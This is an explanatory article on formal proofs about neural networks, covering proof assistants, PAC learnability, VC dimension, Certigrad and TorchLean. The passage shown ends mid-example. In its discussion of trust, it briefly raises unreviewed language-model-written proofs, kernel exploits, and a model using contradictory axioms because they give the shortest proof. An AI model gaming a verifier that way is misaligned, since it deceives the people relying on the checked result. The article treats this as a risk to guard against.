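# Machine-Checked Formalizations of Neural Networks and Learning Theory

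## What a proof assistant checks and what learning theory claims

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the function fits a set of examples. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a function that fits its examples will also do well on new ones. Mathematicians have done most of their proofs in both areas on paper. Over the past ten years or so, a fairly small group of researchers has rewritten part of this mathematics for programs called proof assistants. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the proof assistant checks every proof step.

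Much of the motive for formalization comes from software errors. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) points out that mistakes in machine learning code are unusually hard to detect. A wrong formula may only make a program learn badly, but noisy data, a poor choice of model or rounding trouble can have the same effect on a correct program, and programmers tend to blame those first. The paper's example is a bug report on Theano, a library then almost a decade old. Training of one model kept going wrong midway, and after various experiments the developers decided that the library was probably at fault, but they had not found the cause when the paper went to press. Written proofs also contain errors, and formalization has revealed gaps in standard learning theory textbooks. Some AI safety researchers have a more distant aim, which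 is to prove that an AI system meets a safety requirement before anyone relies on it.

### Writing a proof with a machine

Selsam and colleagues walk through a small case that shows what working with a proof assistant is like. Softplus, a function common in neural networks, is log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer needs its derivative and writes 1/(1 + eˣ). In a proof assistant she can also write down the theorem that her program equals the derivative of softplus for every real number x, and then try to prove it. She unfolds the definitions, gives a command that applies the known rules of differentiation, and the system displays what she still has to prove:

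1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

This is false, so she cannot finish the proof. The right-hand side of the stuck goal is the formula she should have written. Testing at x = 0 would not have revealed the mistake, because both sides equal ½ there.

Commands of this kind, called tactics, are programs that search for proof steps, and they can be long and have bugs. Proof assistants tolerate this because of a design that dates back to Robin Milner's work in Edinburgh in the 1970s. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) describes the centre of this design as a proof kernel, a small piece of code that is the only part of the system able to create theorems. The kernel applies only the inference rules of one logic, so a faulty tactic can fail to produce a theorem but cannot produce a false one. In Isabelle, the programming language enforces this by making each theorem a value of a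 special type, which only the functions that implement the inference rules can create. Isabelle therefore does not need to store proofs. In Lean and Rocq, a tactic builds a complete proof object, which the kernel then checks. Bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten the soundness of Lean as a whole, according to its official manual, The Lean Language Reference.

Nearly all the work in the following sections uses one of three systems.

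- Lean is both a proof assistant and a functional programming language, and its logic treats statements as types and proofs as programs of those types. Its community library, Mathlib, has grown past 107,000 definitions and 220,000 theorems, according to an undated count in the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*.
- Isabelle/HOL uses higher-order logic, a typed logic with functions and sets, and served in the verification of the seL4 operating system and of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. Its refereed library, the Archive of Formal Proofs, had 1,024 entries and about 325,400 lemmas at the end of August 2026, according to the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Statistics*.
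- Rocq, which grew out of an implementation that Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet began in France in 1984, has a logic close to Lean's and can translate certified programs into ordinary languages such as OCaml and Haskell. As the Rocq Prover site explains, its earlier name was Coq, and older papers use that name.

### What a checked proof still leaves to trust

The kernel confirms that a theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file and its imports. An axiom is a statement that a development assumes without proof, and a single false one makes every result that depends on it unreliable. Selsam and colleagues give the example of assuming x/x = 1 and forgetting to exclude x = 0. Then 0 = 0·1 = 0·(0/0) = (0·0)/0 = 0/0 = 1, and from 0 = 1 anything follows, including the correctness of any program. The kernel would accept each step. No general check protects against this, and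 the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that Lean cannot determine whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest.

Lean can list the axioms on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. For ordinary mathematics, the list contains at most three standard axioms, among them the axiom of choice. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean then assumes the statement using a special axiom, which also appears in the list. The editor's check marks are not enough to rule this out, because they appear even when a theorem relies on another whose proof is a sorry. A development with no sorry in it can still rest on axioms that its author declared openly, as several formalizations of machine learning do.

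The kernel is itself software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program get the official kernel to accept a proof of any statement (The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). A September release closed three more routes to a false theorem, which researchers had found with the help of AI models (The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026). These three require deliberately constructed input, so they matter chiefly for proofs from an untrusted source. The risk seems small for a proof written in good faith, but it is larger for one that a language model wrote and nobody reviewed. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts such unreviewed proofs in the same class as attempts to deceive. For these, it advises writing the theorem statement separately in a trusted place and checking the proof with an independently written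 checker as well as the official one.

These precautions do not address what the theorem means. The statement "every network whose squared error is negative classifies all images correctly" has a valid proof, because a square is never negative and so no such network exists. Real theorems can have less obvious problems. They may rest on an assumption that practical networks violate, define "error" in a way that a reader would not expect, or use real numbers where the running program uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Selsam and colleagues concede that using floating-point numbers in their own verified program technically invalidates its specification, the formal statement of what the program must do. Only a human reader who knows the mathematics can judge whether a specification captures the intention.

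### A network with two weights

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers, with no loops. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, the weights, usually adds further constants, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry before passing the result on; the last layer often skips the nonlinear function. With one number as input, one hidden unit and no added constants, such a network can be as small as this:

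f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x)

Once the weights w₁ and w₂ have values, f is an ordinary function. If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, then for the input x = 2 the inner part gives max(0, 2) = 2 and the output is 0.5 · 2 = 1.

Suppose the right answer for x = 2 is 3. A loss measures how bad an output is, and a common choice is the squared difference, here (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases slightly. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 · (1 − 3) = −4. Since w₂ multiplies the inner value 2, the slope for w₂ is −4 · 2 = −8. A change in w₁ is multiplied by w₂ and x before it reaches the output, so the slope for w₁ is −4 · 0.5 · 2 = −4. Software for large networks uses the same method, called reverse-mode differentiation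 or backpropagation, with millions or billions of weights.

One step of gradient descent moves every weight against its slope, scaled by a step size η: new weight = old weight − η · slope. With η = 0.05, the weights become w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 0.9. The output for x = 2 is then 0.9 · 2.4 = 2.16, and the loss drops from 4 to about 0.71. In practice, the loss is an average over many examples, and each step uses a small random batch of them. This is called stochastic gradient descent.

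Even this toy example is not differentiable everywhere. The function max(0, z) has slope 0 when z < 0 and slope 1 when z > 0, but it has no slope at z = 0. Programmers simply pick a value there. Anyone who wants to prove that a program returns "the gradient" must either assume that z is never 0 or define what "the gradient" means at that point.

### Claims about code, about training and about new data

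The toy network shows the difference between three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a program computes what it should. For example, the code for f computes f, or the code for the gradient returns −4 and −8 in the case above and the correct slopes in every other case. Proving this requires calculus and a precise description of what the program does. It requires probability only if the program draws random numbers.

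A claim about training is about where the steps lead, and correct gradients alone do not determine that. With the same gradient but a step size of 0.5, the weights jump to w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 4.5, the output for x = 2 becomes 27, and the loss rises to 576, 144 times its value before the step. In a typical theorem about training, the weights approach a point where the gradient vanishes, or the loss approaches its minimum, if the loss has a certain shape and the step sizes are small enough or shrink at a suitable rate. The theorem does not establish that an actual network's loss has the required shape, and often it does not.

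A network that fits its training data can still do badly on new data. Suppose the true rule is y = 1.5x and the only training example is x = 2, y = 3. Training can reach zero loss, for instance with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1.5, but this network returns 0 for the input −2, where the right answer is −3. The claim that a trained predictor will do well on new examples is a claim about generalization, and it needs an assumption about how those examples relate to the training examples.

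### Error on new data

*A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2021) introduces the standard assumption with the example of a blood test. A patient has a disease exactly when the level of some protein is at or below an unknown threshold t. A scientist has measured the protein in n patients whose disease status she knows, and she wants a rule for diagnosing future patients.

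A hypothesis is a candidate rule that assigns label 1 (ill) or 0 (healthy) to each protein level. The hypothesis class is the set of all rules that the learning algorithm may return, here the rules "1 if x ≤ d, otherwise 0", one for each number d. For neural networks, the class is usually the set of functions obtained by fixing the layers and varying the weights. Different weights can give the same function, and therefore the same hypothesis. In the toy network, w₁ = 1 with w₂ = 0.5 gives the same hypothesis as w₁ = 0.5 with w₂ = 1.

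The training error of a hypothesis is the fraction of the training examples that it labels wrongly. If it mislabels 1 training patient in 20, its training error is 5 percent. Its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new patient from the population. The scientist can calculate the training error but not the true error, because she does not know the probability distribution of protein levels in the population. The two errors can differ greatly. For example, a rule that stores the training patients in a table and answers "healthy" for every level not in the table has a training error of zero. If protein levels practically never repeat, its true error equals the share of the population that has the disease.

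To connect the two errors, learning theory assumes that the training examples are independent samples from one fixed distribution, usually written μ, and that future examples come from the same μ. Independence fails if the 20 readings all come from two patients. The distribution changes if the scientist collects her data in one hospital and the test is then used in a country with a different diet. Even when the assumption holds, the sample may be unrepresentative, since all 20 patients might happen to be healthy. A theorem can therefore guarantee a small true error only with high probability over the choice of the sample.

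### PAC learnability

Leslie Valiant turned this into a definition, probably approximately correct (PAC) learnability. In the form that Tassarotti and colleagues use, a hypothesis class C is PAC learnable when the following holds, with the quantifiers in this order:

- there exist a learning algorithm A and a function g such that,
- for all numbers ε and δ between 0 and 1,
- for every distribution μ on the examples,
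- for every true labelling f that some hypothesis in C matches with error zero,
- and for every n ≥ g(ε, δ),
- if A receives n independent examples from μ with their labels under f, then with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a hypothesis in C whose true error is at most ε.

"Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. For the blood test with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound that Tassarotti and colleagues proved in Lean is 28 patients. The assumption that some hypothesis in C fits the labels perfectly is strong. Agnostic PAC learning, a variant, drops it and requires only that the returned hypothesis do almost as well as the best one in the class.

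The order of the quantifiers matters. The function g comes before μ, so the scientist can look up how many patients she needs without knowing anything about the population. If g came after μ, each distribution could have its own sample size, and the statement would be much weaker. Suppose the hypotheses are all possible labellings of the whole numbers, and the algorithm memorizes its examples and answers 0 elsewhere. For any one distribution, a large enough sample will probably cover nearly all the probability, so the weaker statement holds, but PAC learnability fails. Whatever value n someone proposes for g(0.1, 0.1), μ could be uniform over 1,000n numbers. The sample then contains at most a thousandth of them, and some labelling makes the algorithm wrong on about half of the rest. Both versions are legitimate theorems to attempt in a proof assistant, and they differ only in the position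 of one symbol.

### VC dimension

When labels are 0 or 1, whether a class is PAC learnable depends on its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling those points 0 or 1, some hypothesis in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if the class shatters arbitrarily large sets.

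The threshold rules "1 if x ≤ d, otherwise 0" have dimension 1. A single point can receive either label, since d can lie above or below it. Two points a < b have four possible labellings, and threshold rules can produce only three of them. Both points get 1 if d ≥ b, both get 0 if d < a, and a gets 1 while b gets 0 if a ≤ d < b. Giving a the label 0 and b the label 1 would require d < a and b ≤ d, hence b < a, which contradicts a < b. The argument must cover every pair of points, and it does, because a single pair that could be labelled in all four ways would make the dimension at least 2. Rules that assign 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it have dimension 2. They can label two points in all four ways, but with three points they can never give 1 to the outer two and 0 to the middle one.

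A class that meets some technical conditions is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed to learn it grows roughly in proportion to that dimension. The class of all labellings of the whole numbers shatters every finite set, so its VC dimension is infinite and no function g exists for it.

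## Certigrad and its proof that sampled gradients are unbiased

In the softplus example, a stuck proof revealed the correct formula. Selsam and colleagues used the same approach on a larger scale to build Certigrad, a complete system for training neural networks, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2017. They wrote it in Lean together with a proof that it computes gradients correctly, and they describe this as the first use of machine-checked proof in developing a machine learning system. Their theorem is much harder to prove than the one about softplus because it covers every network that a user can assemble from Certigrad's operations, and these networks may draw random numbers while they run.

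### Networks that draw random numbers

A computation graph represents a network as a set of nodes, most of which compute a value from the values of other nodes. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, extended the idea to networks with randomness. Their graphs have no loops and contain three kinds of node:

- Input nodes hold values from outside, including the weights.
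- Deterministic nodes apply a fixed function to the values they receive.
- Stochastic nodes draw a random value from a probability distribution, which may depend on the values they receive.

In Certigrad, the last nodes of the graph hold costs. The loss is the expected value of their sum, that is, the sum's average over all possible random draws.

Ordinary backpropagation can compute the wrong gradient when a graph contains random nodes. For example, a graph might have one weight θ, a stochastic node x that draws from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the cost x². The average cost is θ² + 1, so its gradient is 2θ. But a single run of the graph yields one drawn number, such as x = 1.5, and ordinary backpropagation would treat that number as a constant and return a gradient of 0.

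Two standard methods get around this. The score function estimator multiplies the cost by the slope of the draw's log-probability with respect to θ, which gives x² · (x − θ) here. The pathwise derivative rewrites x as θ + z, where z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and differentiates (θ + z)² to get 2(θ + z). If θ = 1 and x = 1.5, the score function estimator gives 1.125 and the pathwise derivative gives 3, while the true gradient is 2. Either estimate can be wrong in a single run, but both are unbiased, meaning that they equal the true gradient on average.

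Schulman and colleagues combined the two methods into one rule for graphs of any shape. The rule is ordinary backpropagation with an extra term at each stochastic node. The term is the slope of the log-probability of that node's draw, multiplied by the sum of all the costs the node influences. Certigrad's central program, bprop, implements this stochastic backpropagation.

### The theorem

Write g for a graph, θ for its weight, X for the values at all the nodes in one run, and cost(g, X) for the sum of the final nodes. The main theorem of Selsam and colleagues is that, for every g and θ that meet four preconditions,

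E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)]

The left side is the average output of the program, and the right side is the gradient of the average cost. This equation is simplified to one weight and plain numbers. The Lean proof also covers several weights at once and tensors, which are arrays of numbers of any shape.

The equation constrains only the average of the sampled gradients. For the small graph above, a program that flipped a coin and returned either 2θ + 1000 or 2θ − 1000 would also satisfy it, but those gradients would be useless for training. The theorem doesn't cover step sizes or sequences of training steps, so training can still diverge. It also implies nothing about error on new data or how a trained network behaves in use. Certigrad will compute unbiased gradients of whatever cost function the programmer enters, even one that rewards wrong answers.

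### Two readings of one distribution

To state the theorem in Lean, Selsam and colleagues needed probability distributions that a person could reason about and a computer could run. They reason about a distribution on lists of n numbers using its expectation operator, which takes a function f of such a list and returns the average value of f. To run the distribution, they use a sampling program that takes the state of a random number generator and returns n numbers and the generator's new state.

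In Certigrad, programmers write each distribution once, as an expression, and two Lean functions translate it, one into an expectation operator and the other into a sampling program. If programmers wrote the operator and the program separately, they could easily prove a theorem about one distribution and sample from another. They can build expressions in three ways.

- "Sample" takes a basic distribution, such as a normal distribution. As an expectation operator, it integrates the density times f. As a program, it calls the matching random number routine.
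- "Det" takes a fixed list of numbers. The average of f is then simply f of that list, and the program returns the list without touching the generator.
- "Compose" takes a distribution and a rule that gives a further distribution for each of its possible outcomes x. The expectation operator averages f under the further distribution for each x, and then averages the results over x. The program draws x, then runs the program for the further distribution with the generator's new state.

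The cost in the small graph is the composition of a normal draw x with the deterministic value x². It can be read as a program that draws a number and squares it, or as an expectation operator that maps a function f to the integral of f(x²) times the normal density.

Both translations follow the same three constructions, so if the density and sampling routine of each basic distribution agree, the two translations of anything users build from them agree too. Certigrad assumes that the basic distributions meet this condition, but does not prove it. If the sampling routine for the normal distribution drew numbers with the wrong variance, the theorem would still hold, because it is about the expectation operator, but the gradients from the running program could be biased.

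*Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2020) describes two drawbacks of representing programs as distributions in this general way. Composition introduces integrals, which Lean cannot simplify just by running the program, and machine learning researchers rarely reason this way on paper.

### A program that grew out of its proof

Selsam and colleagues began the proof before they had a real program. Their first version of bprop returned 0 for every graph. They made the program recurse over a data structure whenever the proof seemed to need induction over it. When Lean showed that a branch had to return a value with a certain average, they worked backwards to a formula, much as with softplus. The resulting program was simple but slow, because it handled one weight at a time and recalculated intermediate results each time it needed them.

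The fast version handles all weights together and stores intermediate results for reuse (memoization). This time the authors wrote the code first and then tried to prove that it always gives the same answer as the slow version. The code was short, but the attempt revealed two mistakes. The paper calls one conceptual and the other syntactic, without giving details. It does not compare the proof with ordinary testing, so it is hard to know whether a few good tests would have caught both.

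Certigrad's developers also report that the method substantially increased their total workload but made the work less mentally demanding, because they did not have to keep in mind how all the parts of the system fitted together. They finished the main proof before proving most of the lemmas it relied on. Those lemmas turned out to be true apart from a few missing preconditions, and proving them revealed no further bugs in the program.

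### Four preconditions

Without conditions on g and θ, the equation is false. Selsam and colleagues discovered what was missing when they ran into goals they could not prove. In the final theorem, the graph and weight must meet these conditions:

- The graph is well formed. For example, every node has its own identifier, and every final node holds a single number.
- The necessary gradients exist, whatever values the random draws take.
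- All the integrals in the statement exist.
- The gradient can move inside the integrals in the expected loss.

The condition on gradients generalizes one from Schulman and colleagues, and the structure of the graph determines which nodes it applies to. Suppose z is a standard normal draw and the cost is 1 if θ + z > 0 and 0 otherwise. The slope of this cost is 0 wherever it exists, yet increasing θ makes a cost of 1 more likely, so the pathwise derivative gives the wrong answer. The condition excludes this graph. It allows a graph in which a stochastic node draws x from a normal distribution with mean θ and the cost is 1 if x > 0 and 0 otherwise, because the score function estimator doesn't need the slope of the cost. The condition seems stricter than necessary for max(0, z), which has no slope at z = 0, because it covers every possible draw, even if a random draw hits that point with probability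 zero. The paper's example network uses softplus, a smooth function of similar shape.

The integral that defines an expected loss can fail to exist even when every run gives a finite loss. For example, if x is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the loss is exp(x²), the expected loss is infinite.

Moving a gradient inside an integral seems harmless, but it can also fail. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the cost be

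(θ³/x²) · exp(−θ²/x)

For each fixed x > 0, this is a smooth function of θ whose slope at θ = 0 is 0, so the average of these slopes is also 0. But the average cost is θ · exp(−θ²), whose slope at θ = 0 is 1. Backpropagation would therefore return 0 in every run, although the true gradient is 1. At this step, the proof that Schulman and colleagues published requires only that the integrand be differentiable, and the example meets that requirement. They do refer readers to a textbook for the technical conditions in the case of a single random variable. Nobody would train a network with this cost, but a theorem about all graphs has to exclude it, as Certigrad's does.

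Anyone who wants the guarantee for a particular network must show that it meets all four conditions. No algorithm can decide this for every possible graph, but in practice most models meet them for simple reasons, and Selsam and colleagues wrote a tactic that searches for the proof. They used it to verify the gradients of the model in their experiment.

### Two verified transformations

That model was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of random numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. An encoder turns the image into means μ and standard deviations σ. A stochastic node draws numbers from the normal distributions they define, and a decoder turns the numbers back into an image. The loss is the reconstruction error plus the KL divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the standard normal distribution.

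A program can estimate the KL divergence from the drawn numbers, but an exact formula makes the gradients less noisy. People usually derive such formulas by hand and can easily make mistakes. The paper's example is an integral that forms part of this KL divergence, the average log-density of the standard normal distribution under the encoder's distribution. In one dimension the correct value is

−½(σ² + μ² + log 2π)

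and the hypothetical programmer gets the sign of μ² wrong. The two formulas agree when μ = 0, so a test at that value would miss the mistake. With the wrong sign, this part of the cost falls as μ moves away from 0, and training would push the means in the wrong direction. All the programmer would notice at first is that the results look disappointing.

Certigrad can automatically replace the sampled KL term with the exact formula, and it includes a general proof that this replacement is sound. It also includes a verified transformation called reparameterization. This takes a node that draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and replaces it with three nodes, one that draws from the standard normal distribution, one that multiplies by σ and one that adds μ. This is the same step as writing x = θ + z in the small example. With θ = 1, the score function estimator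 there has variance 30 and the pathwise derivative has variance 4, so averaging score function estimates to the same precision would take 7.5 times as many draws.

Applying both transformations in turn to a simple autoencoder produces the training method that Diederik Kingma and Max Welling published a few years earlier. The user can therefore write the version that is easier to understand and let Certigrad derive the one that trains well.

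### The experiment

Selsam and colleagues trained this autoencoder on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and compared it with the same model in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. The encoder and the decoder had two layers each, and both systems used the Adam optimizer and ran on two CPU cores. The loss fell at the same rate in both. Certigrad took 7 percent longer per pass through the training data.

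Lean checks the proof once during development, so it does not slow the program down. Training spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which Certigrad does with Eigen, an optimized C++ library. The comparison is therefore largely between Eigen and TensorFlow's own matrix code. It is good evidence that a verified program need not be slow, but a test of one small model on two CPU cores shows little about how Certigrad would perform on the graphics processors that people use for large networks.

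### How far "bug-free" goes

Selsam and colleagues use "bug-free" in the paper's title to mean without errors relative to a specification. The program that trained on MNIST differs from the one in the proof in ways that matter for this claim, including its use of floating-point numbers. With these, even the correct derivative of softplus, eˣ/(1 + eˣ), can go wrong. At x = 1000 its true value is almost exactly 1, but e¹⁰⁰⁰ is too large for a standard 64-bit floating-point number, so the computer replaces it with infinity, divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number". Selsam and colleagues reply that such errors are well understood, that further proofs could exclude them, and that they differ in kind from the mathematical mistakes their method targets. Later work, notably *TorchLean* (2026), models floating-point arithmetic explicitly.

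The proof and the running program also differ in their matrix operations. The proof is about operations defined in Lean, while the program calls Eigen through a small amount of C++ code. If Eigen computed something different, the theorem would not apply to the program. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests that developers who need more assurance could verify the matrix code too. Until someone does, the matching loss curves are the main evidence that neither Eigen nor floating-point arithmetic spoiled the gradients.

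Certigrad's most debatable choice is to declare the real numbers, the integral and the gradient in Lean and assume their familiar properties as axioms, instead of constructing them. One axiom, for instance, is that the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients if both functions are differentiable. Certigrad proves further facts from these axioms, such as the gradient rule for softplus. If one of the axioms were false, such as x/x = 1 for every x, Lean would accept a correctness proof even for the first bprop, which always returned 0.

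The first draft of Certigrad carried this risk because its developers left integrability conditions out of their axioms to save effort. An axiom that let gradients move inside every integral would allow a proof of 1 = 0 from the cost (θ³/x²) · exp(−θ²/x). They defend the shortcut by arguing that the omitted conditions almost always hold in machine learning, and that someone who is not trying to cheat is very unlikely to exploit the contradiction by accident. They later repaired the axioms and carried the missing conditions through the whole development, which added the two preconditions about integrals to the theorem but required no changes to the implementation. They write that, in hindsight, they had already removed all the bugs before the repair. Tristan and colleagues, who wanted to avoid extra axioms in their own work, summarize the defense as a claim that writing formal proofs helps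 eliminate mistakes even if some axioms are wrong.

This defense is convincing as a claim about debugging, because the proof attempt revealed the two memoization errors while the axioms were still unsound. It is weaker as support for the finished theorem, because nobody has proved the repaired axioms consistent, and readers have to rely on the authors' care in choosing them. The defense also assumes a human author with honest intentions. An automatic search or a language model might use a contradiction in the axioms because it gives the shortest proof.

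Developers no longer need to assume as much of this mathematics. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) presents a differentiation command built on Mathlib's derivative rules. The command's proofs for 500 randomly generated functions of one variable use only Lean's three standard axioms.

### What became of the code

Selsam and colleagues published the complete development on GitHub. They wrote it for an early version of Lean, and it would need translation to run in the current version, Lean 4. Later researchers seem to have taken up the idea more than the code. When Tristan and colleagues needed probability theory in Lean three years later, they wrote about 2,500 lines of their own on top of Mathlib's measure theory. In July 2025, Johnson asked on the Lean community's chat forum how a beginner might formalize backpropagation (*Backpropagation formalized in Lean*). The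 only reply came from another relative newcomer to Lean and did not mention Certigrad. This is thin evidence that Certigrad is not widely used, since a widely used library would probably have come up.

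## TorchLean and a single formal meaning for a network

Certigrad ran a different program from the one in its proof, and ordinary practice has more gaps like this. A team might train a network in PyTorch, a machine learning library, and export it to ONNX, a file format for exchanging networks. A separate tool then proves a property of the exported file, and a compiler rewrites the network for the graphics processor that will run it. The trained, exported, verified and deployed networks are different objects, so a property proved of one may not hold for another.

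TorchLean is a Lean 4 framework that tries to close these gaps. Users define a network once, and the framework runs, differentiates and verifies that definition. Robert Joseph George and five colleagues presented it in February 2026 and revised their paper, *TorchLean*, in May.

The paper describes several ways the four objects can come to differ. Some export tools run the network once and record the operations, so if the program contains an "if", the exported file has only the branch that this run took. ONNX also revises its operator definitions, so the meaning of a file can depend on the version that a tool implements. Tools may also use different rules for padding the edges of an image. After such a mistake, a tool can still produce a valid proof, but the proof is about a different network from the intended one.

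### Tensors with their shape in the type

Most machine learning libraries check tensor shapes only when the program runs. They also stretch a small tensor to fit a larger one (broadcasting), so a shape mistake can produce a plausible wrong answer instead of an error. In TorchLean, the shape is part of a tensor's type. A tensor of shape [4, 2] is a function that takes an index below 4 and returns a tensor of shape [2], which takes an index below 2 and returns a number. If a layer that outputs 8 numbers feeds a layer that expects 7, Lean rejects the program before it runs.

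Suppose a program stores the scores of 32 images for 10 classes in a matrix with 32 rows and 10 columns, and should add one constant per class. In TorchLean, the program must explicitly stretch the 10 constants to the shape of the matrix, and Lean rejects the program if it matches them to the axis of length 32. But if the batch contains 10 images, both axes have length 10, and type checking cannot detect a mix-up. Someone then has to read the stretching step to check that it matches the constants to the right axis.

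### One graph, several kinds of number

TorchLean translates a network into a computation graph, stored as a numbered list of nodes. Each node has an operation, the numbers of the earlier nodes that supply its inputs, and an output shape. Evaluation processes the nodes in order, and proofs can use induction on the list.

The graph does not fix what kind of number flows through it. Take the toy network f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x) with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5. The same graph has four readings:

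- Over real numbers, the input 2 gives exactly 1. Theorems about derivatives use this reading.
- Over 32-bit floating-point numbers, every operation also rounds its result.
- Over intervals, an input anywhere between 1 and 3 gives an output between 0.5 and 1.5.
- Over affine bounds, each node has two straight-line functions of the input, one below its value and one above. For inputs between 1 and 3, both lines are 0.5x.

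The proofs and bounds refer to this graph, so the translation into it matters. TorchLean proves that, for a restricted class of programs, the graph returns the same result as the source program or fails with the same error. It has no such theorem for arbitrary programs. Users can also run a program directly, and TorchLean then records the operations as they happen. A second theorem guarantees that some graph has the same values and gradients as that run. The graph cannot contain loops or branches that depend on the data, so a network that processes a sequence step by step has to be written out for a fixed length.

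### The theorem about backpropagation

For a graph G with several outputs, the derivative at an input x is a table of slopes called the Jacobian, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Backpropagation also takes a seed, a list with one weight per output. The theorem in *TorchLean* is

backprop(G, x, seed) = (DG(x))ᵀ · seed

where DG(x) is the Jacobian and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. A loss is a single output, so the seed is 1 and the result is the gradient.

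In a small example graph, the input v feeds two nodes, p = v² and q = 5v. At v = 3, the slopes are 6 for p and 5 for q. The seed (1, 0) gives the slope of p alone, which is 6, and the seed (1, 1) gives the slope of p + q, which is 6 + 5 = 11. This matches the derivative of v² + 5v, which is 2v + 5. With the seed (1, 1), a program that overwrote the first contribution with the second, instead of adding them, would return 5 or 6 depending on the order in which it visited the nodes. Real networks often reuse values, for instance when a layer adds its input to its output, so a proof restricted to simple chains of layers would miss this kind of bug.

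The theorem assumes that every operation in the graph is locally correct, meaning that its backward rule returns the operation's transposed derivative applied to the weights it receives. TorchLean proves this once per operation, and induction along the node list extends the result to any graph built from those operations. The May paper's list of these operations includes matrix multiplication, convolution, softmax, unmasked attention and the usual losses, but not pooling, random number generation or complete GPT-style networks. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the random nodes that made Certigrad's proof difficult, but it uses Mathlib's definition of the derivative, whereas Certigrad assumed the properties of gradients as axioms.

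The function max(0, z), called ReLU, again needs separate treatment at 0. For graphs with ReLU, the theorem holds at a given input only if no ReLU receives exactly 0 there. When one does, the program still returns a fixed value, but TorchLean does not claim that this value is the derivative, and it may not be. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x everywhere and so has slope 1, but backpropagation returns 0 at x = 0 if the program uses the common choice of 0 for ReLU's slope at 0. A ReLU does sometimes receive exactly 0. If a network's added constants start at 0 and the image is completely black, every unit in the first layer receives 0.

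The proof first establishes an identity that needs no calculus. Pushing a small input change forward through the graph and combining the resulting output changes using the seed gives the input change times the result of backpropagation. In the example, a change of 0.1 in v becomes 0.6 in p and 0.5 in q by the forward rules, and the seed (1, 1) combines these to 1.1, which equals 0.1 · 11. A second stage connects the identity to derivatives over the real numbers. The paper lists floating-point numbers among the types for which the first stage holds. This seems too broad, because the argument requires multiplication to distribute over addition, and rounding breaks that law.

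### Four kinds of arithmetic

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Adding another 1 still gives 16,777,216, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. The order of additions can therefore change a result, and graphics processors do not always add in the same order.

TorchLean's *Floating Point Semantics*, a chapter of the project's guide, therefore separates four layers of arithmetic:

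- exact real numbers;
- a model that computes each operation exactly and then rounds, which suits proofs about accumulated error;
- IEEE32Exec, a model of 32-bit arithmetic down to the individual bits, including infinities and "not a number";
- the arithmetic of the actual processor and its libraries.

The first three are Lean definitions. TorchLean proves that the rounding model and IEEE32Exec agree on basic operations such as addition, multiplication and square root, as long as no result overflows or is "not a number".

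TorchLean can't prove a similar link to the processor, because Lean's kernel has no definition of the built-in floating-point operations. A theorem about the running program must therefore assume that the processor matches IEEE32Exec. Functions such as eˣ add another difficulty, because the IEEE floating-point standard largely leaves them to software libraries, and two machines that both follow the standard may return different values.

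Rounding errors can make a robustness claim false even for a verified network. TorchLean's *BugZoo*, a collection of typical failures, cites work from 2020 in which Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used numerical error to refute such claims.

### Bounds for a whole range of inputs

A common verification question is whether a classifier keeps its answer when the input changes slightly. Testing cannot settle this because there are too many possible inputs. Interval bound propagation instead computes lower and upper bounds on every node's value.

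Consider a network with two hidden neurons and an input x between −1 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x + 2), h₂ = max(0, x), y = h₁ − h₂

Let y be the correct class's score minus its rival's, so the answer is safe if y > 0 for every allowed x. Since x + 2 lies between 1 and 3, so does h₁. The second neuron, h₂, lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the largest h₂ from the smallest h₁ gives a lower bound on y of 1 − 1 = 0, and subtracting the smallest h₂ from the largest h₁ gives an upper bound of 3 − 0 = 3. The bounds [0, 3] are correct but do not prove y > 0, even though y always lies between 1 and 2. The method loses precision because h₁ is smallest at x = −1 and h₂ is largest at x = 1, so no single input produces both values.

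Affine bounds keep track of x. The first neuron is exactly x + 2, because its input is never negative. The second bends at 0, so the method encloses it between two lines. The upper line joins the ends of the curve and is 0.5x + 0.5. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 will do as the lower one. Then y is at least

x + 2 − (0.5x + 0.5) = 0.5x + 1.5,

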